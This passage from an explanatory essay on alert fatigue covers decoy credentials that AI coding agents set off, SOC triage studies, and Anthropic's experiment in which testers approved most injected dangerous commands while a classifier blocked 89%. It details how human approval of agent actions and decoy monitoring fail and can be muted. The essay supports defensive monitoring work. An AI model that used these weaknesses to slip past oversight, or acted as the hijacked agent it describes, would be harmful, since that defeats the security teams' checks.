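The paper cites other experiments in which people who couldn't check an alarm tended to respond to every alarm or to none. The alert email triggered by a decoy AWS key contains little that an analyst could check, so a team that can't see the agent's session log may be especially likely to stop responding to these alerts.

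### What analysts say about their alarms

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied staff in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. It surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often report events that didn't happen, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

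The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives, but said "we still have to look at them." This was one person's impression, and another participant reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by "false positive", some distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. These analysts used "false alarm" more narrowly than usual, for an alarm with no real security event behind it. For example, one company's alarm for database attacks looked for "drop table", a command that deletes data, and went off every time a customer sold a piece of furniture with that name. An alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps was a benign trigger. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

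The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may help explain why studies disagree. Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff didn't consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who regards benign triggers as correct alarms could spend most of the day on them and still say that false positives aren't a major problem.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe incentives that make fatigue worse. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick checks. Analysts who monitor other companies' systems may report every doubtful alarm to the customer for fear of missing one, leaving the customer to deal with the excess.

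Analysts may also check some alerts less carefully to cope with the workload. *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness* (Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen, 2025) reports that 12 analysts interviewed from five SOCs alternated between attentive and automatic work. This may be a reasonable way to get through a shift, but it is risky if an analyst handles a hostile alert automatically because it looks like earlier harmless ones.

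Such shortcuts are hard to see in an analyst's results. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a working SOC judged real alarms from their own systems. They were right about 83% of the alarms but could rarely give a correct justification. When nearly all alerts are harmless, an analyst can be right almost every time by closing them unread, so a team needs to check analysts' reasons as well as their verdicts.

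The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target shows that a correct alarm can go unanswered. Target's new detection software found the thieves' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. This is plausible, but the case doesn't prove that earlier false alarms were the reason.

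### How many alerts teams receive

Researchers have published literature surveys on alert fatigue, including one by Tariq and colleagues (2025) in *ACM Computing Surveys*, cited in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026). Field measurements are less common. Yang, Chen and colleagues write in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that earlier research had studied excessive alerts mostly through interviews and questionnaires.

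For *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues recorded alerts from 44 servers at a company that runs business software for its customers. Six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in under six days. Of these, 1,866 came from an attack the researchers had simulated, which leaves about 2,300 harmless alerts a day from a single security tool. The count doesn't show how many alerts the company's analysts ignored.

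Figures on ignored alerts mostly come from companies that sell monitoring software and benefit from making the problem look large. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* gives an average of 2,992 security alerts a day per organisation, of which 63% receive no response. Even if the 63% is accurate, some of those alerts may not have needed a response. Computer Weekly reports a survey of IT operations staff and engineers by the software company Splunk, in which three-quarters of UK respondents had suffered outages because of missed alerts, but the survey wasn't about intruders.

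### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic published data on a similar problem in Claude Code, which asks users to approve certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject far more of the plans Claude presents, 39%, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they have less to disagree with in a routine command.

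Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

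The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Using both would have blocked 943, because the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group could contain more careless people. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to randomize when the dangerous prompt appears and compare testers who had all planned to do the same amount of work.

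Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that an Anthropic employee had claimed the month before publication that auto mode's risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a dangerous command than most users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

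The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how analysts handle decoy alerts, although approval prompts also require people to notice a rare dangerous case among many harmless ones. A prompt interrupts the person who wants the work done, and approving it ends the interruption. A decoy alert usually goes to a security analyst who doesn't need the agent's task to finish. Developers may also answer hundreds of prompts a day, while a good decoy should produce a few alerts a month. On the other hand, a prompt shows the exact command before it runs, and a decoy alert often shows only that something touched a file. The 13.6% does show that asking a person to check every action can provide very little protection.

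Anthropic's data also shows how people mute warnings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Each rule spares the user many harmless prompts, but it also suppresses the prompts for any dangerous commands it covers. Similarly, a security team that silences a decoy's alerts for an approved agent gets no alert if that agent touches the decoy for a harmful reason.

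### Why decoys have more trust to lose

Analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study trusted alarms that they had designed for their own organisation and expected each other to respond to them immediately. A decoy starts with the same trust because the team chose where to put it and knows why it fires. Its seller may also have promised almost no false alarms.

A simple model shows how quickly harmless alerts can use up that trust. Suppose a team's initial belief is equivalent to having already seen a + b alerts from a decoy, of which a were hostile and b harmless. After n more alerts, all harmless, the team should expect the next one to be hostile with probability

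a / (a + b + n)

For a decoy that the team believes to be 90% reliable, a is 9 and b is 1. For an ordinary detection rule that analysts expect to be right 1% of the time, a is 1 and b is 99.

| Harmless alerts in a row | Expected reliability of the decoy | Expected reliability of the ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.95% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.83% |
| 80 | 10% | 0.56% |

With one harmless alert per working day, the reliability analysts expect from the decoy falls from 90% to 30% in four weeks, while their opinion of the ordinary rule barely changes. The starting beliefs are invented, and a team that started out more certain would take longer to change its mind.

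Even at 30%, the decoy is far more informative than the ordinary rule, but the team planned its response for an alert that was almost certainly real. That response might include waking an analyst at night, disconnecting the laptop and replacing every key on it. People will do this for a probable intruder but will soon resent doing it for a developer's agent. The procedure for an ordinary rule already allows for doubt, so another harmless alert changes little.

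Catching a real intruder could restore the team's confidence in a decoy, but that may not happen for years. If a decoy catches one intruder every two years and an agent touches it once a week, the team will get about 100 harmless alerts before the real one, and it may mute or remove the decoy before then.

None of the experiments above used decoys, so it is only an inference that a few weeks of false alarms can end their use. Grafana Labs kept its decoys after employees set some off, so a handful of harmless touches don't always have that effect. But Grafana Labs could ask those employees what had happened, and following up on alerts takes much more time when an agent causes one every day.

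### Grouping alerts by session

Grouping each session's alerts into one case saves work but doesn't make the cases more reliable. Suppose 20 honest sessions produce three alerts each and one hostile session produces 15. The hostile session accounts for 20% of the 75 alerts but, after grouping, only one of the 21 cases (4.8%). If analysts match their response to reliability, as the students did, they might take the grouped cases less seriously. The team can reduce this risk by using the number and variety of alerts in each case to decide which to open first.

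Uetz and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on eight sets of alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from the company with 44 servers. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert would rank above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect.

| Ranking method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Severity assigned by the rule's author | 0.72 |
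| How many different rules fired on the same machine or network address within an hour | 0.87 |
| How rare the type of alert was that day | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of five methods | 0.92 |

Variety works because a misconfigured program tends to set off the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several steps sets off different ones. The poor result for rarity should concern teams that use decoys, since people often treat an alert as serious just because it is rare, and an attack that generates a lot of activity can make its own alerts common.

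The good scores depend partly on later alerts, because most of the methods used alerts from both before and after the one they were ranking. When the combination could use only earlier alerts, its score fell to 0.75, little better than ranking by severity. An analyst who needs to stop an agent within minutes would therefore get much less help from the ranking than one who reviews cases the next day.

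Ranking by variety could also overrate harmless agents and underrate thieves when decoys are involved. A harmless agent that reads several credential files, runs unusual commands and tries a key may set off many different rules, as Sophos's customers found, while a careful thief may touch only one decoy. Decoys are valuable because a single touch can reveal such a thief, and a system that waits for other signs loses that advantage. The team should let grouping raise a decoy alert's priority but never lower it below the level the alert would have by itself.

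### Automated first review

Software can also screen alerts and pass only some of them to a person. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on such systems going back to 2015. For example, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack.

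A first reviewer could help a great deal with decoy alerts. Suppose the reviewer correctly closes 95% of harmless alerts and passes on 90% of hostile ones. For the read trigger that produced 200 false alarms a day, false alarms would fall to 10 a day and precision would rise from 0.02% to about 0.4%. The team could then investigate every alert. Fatigue would remain a problem, though, because the team would still receive about 250 harmless alerts for each hostile one.

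Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence that software can outperform a tired person, but the testers and the classifier were judging clearly dangerous commands, whereas many decoy alerts involve an ordinary file read whose cause isn't obvious. Performance also varies greatly with the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate study in which auto mode with an older model missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

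An automated reviewer trained on analysts' past decisions can learn their bad habits. If a tired team has closed every decoy alert from Claude Code as harmless, the reviewer will probably close the next one too. The quality of those decisions also depends on what the analysts knew. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, note that companies that monitor alerts for other organisations have limited insight into their customers' business. Their analysts may not know which agents a customer has approved or what those agents are supposed to do.

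Spot checks of closed alerts won't reveal many mistakes. In the example, the reviewer closes about 3,800 harmless alerts a month and wrongly closes one hostile alert about every 11 months. A random sample of 100 closed alerts would almost never include the hostile one. To measure how often the reviewer makes this mistake, the team needs test alerts whose cause it already knows.

### Drills with known-hostile touches

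In a drill, someone on the security team touches a decoy as an attacker would and checks whether the analysts respond correctly. Anthropic used much the same method in its experiment when it replaced a harmless prompt with a dangerous one. The experiment shows that a drill can measure attention, but Anthropic didn't test whether repeated drills improve it.

The closest evidence for an improvement is an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. One group trained on simulated alarms, 52% of which were real threats, while another group's training set had only 12%. Both then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more real threats in training caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. This supports training analysts on many hostile examples, but the experiment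 didn't test whether occasional drills keep people attentive for months.

Drills can also raise the share of alerts that deserve a full response. If a decoy produces f false alarms a month and the team wants a share r of all its alerts to be realistic attacks, it needs about

fr / (1 − r)

drills a month, ignoring the few real attacks. For a use trigger with four false alarms a month, four drills would raise the share to 50%. A read trigger with 200 false alarms a day would need 200 drills a day, so drills can't rescue a badly placed decoy.

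Analysts may also start to assume that a convincing alert is a drill, just as they might have assumed that it came from a harmless agent. The team can limit this by running drills rarely and without notice, and by expecting a full investigation each time. It should also run some sessions in which a harmless agent touches the same decoy. Otherwise analysts could pass every drill by treating all alerts as hostile, without having to tell a hijacked agent from a harmless one.

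A few successful drills don't prove much. If analysts respond correctly to 20 drills in a row, they could still be missing up to about 14% of the kind of attack being simulated. But if they miss three of the first five, the team knows it has a serious problem before a real attack happens.

### Fewer harmless alerts

Grouping and automated review deal with alerts that already exist. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that many machine-learning systems for SOCs are "end of pipe" solutions because they filter excess alerts without addressing the cause. With decoys, the cause is often a poor location or a trigger that fires on ordinary reading. Fixing these problems may also help analysts handle the remaining alerts faster. In the login experiment, people needed 15.6 seconds per alarm when half were false and 21.4 seconds when 86% were.

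Better communication can prevent some investigations too. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge in ICMP traffic, which computers use to test network connections. The networking team sat beside the analysts but couldn't explain it, and they eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. A new coding agent, or a new model inside an approved one, could cause the same confusion when it opens decoys that the old one left alone. If the security team knows the rollout date, it can compare alerts from before and after and ask the developers about the first few touches while they still remember what they asked the agent to do.
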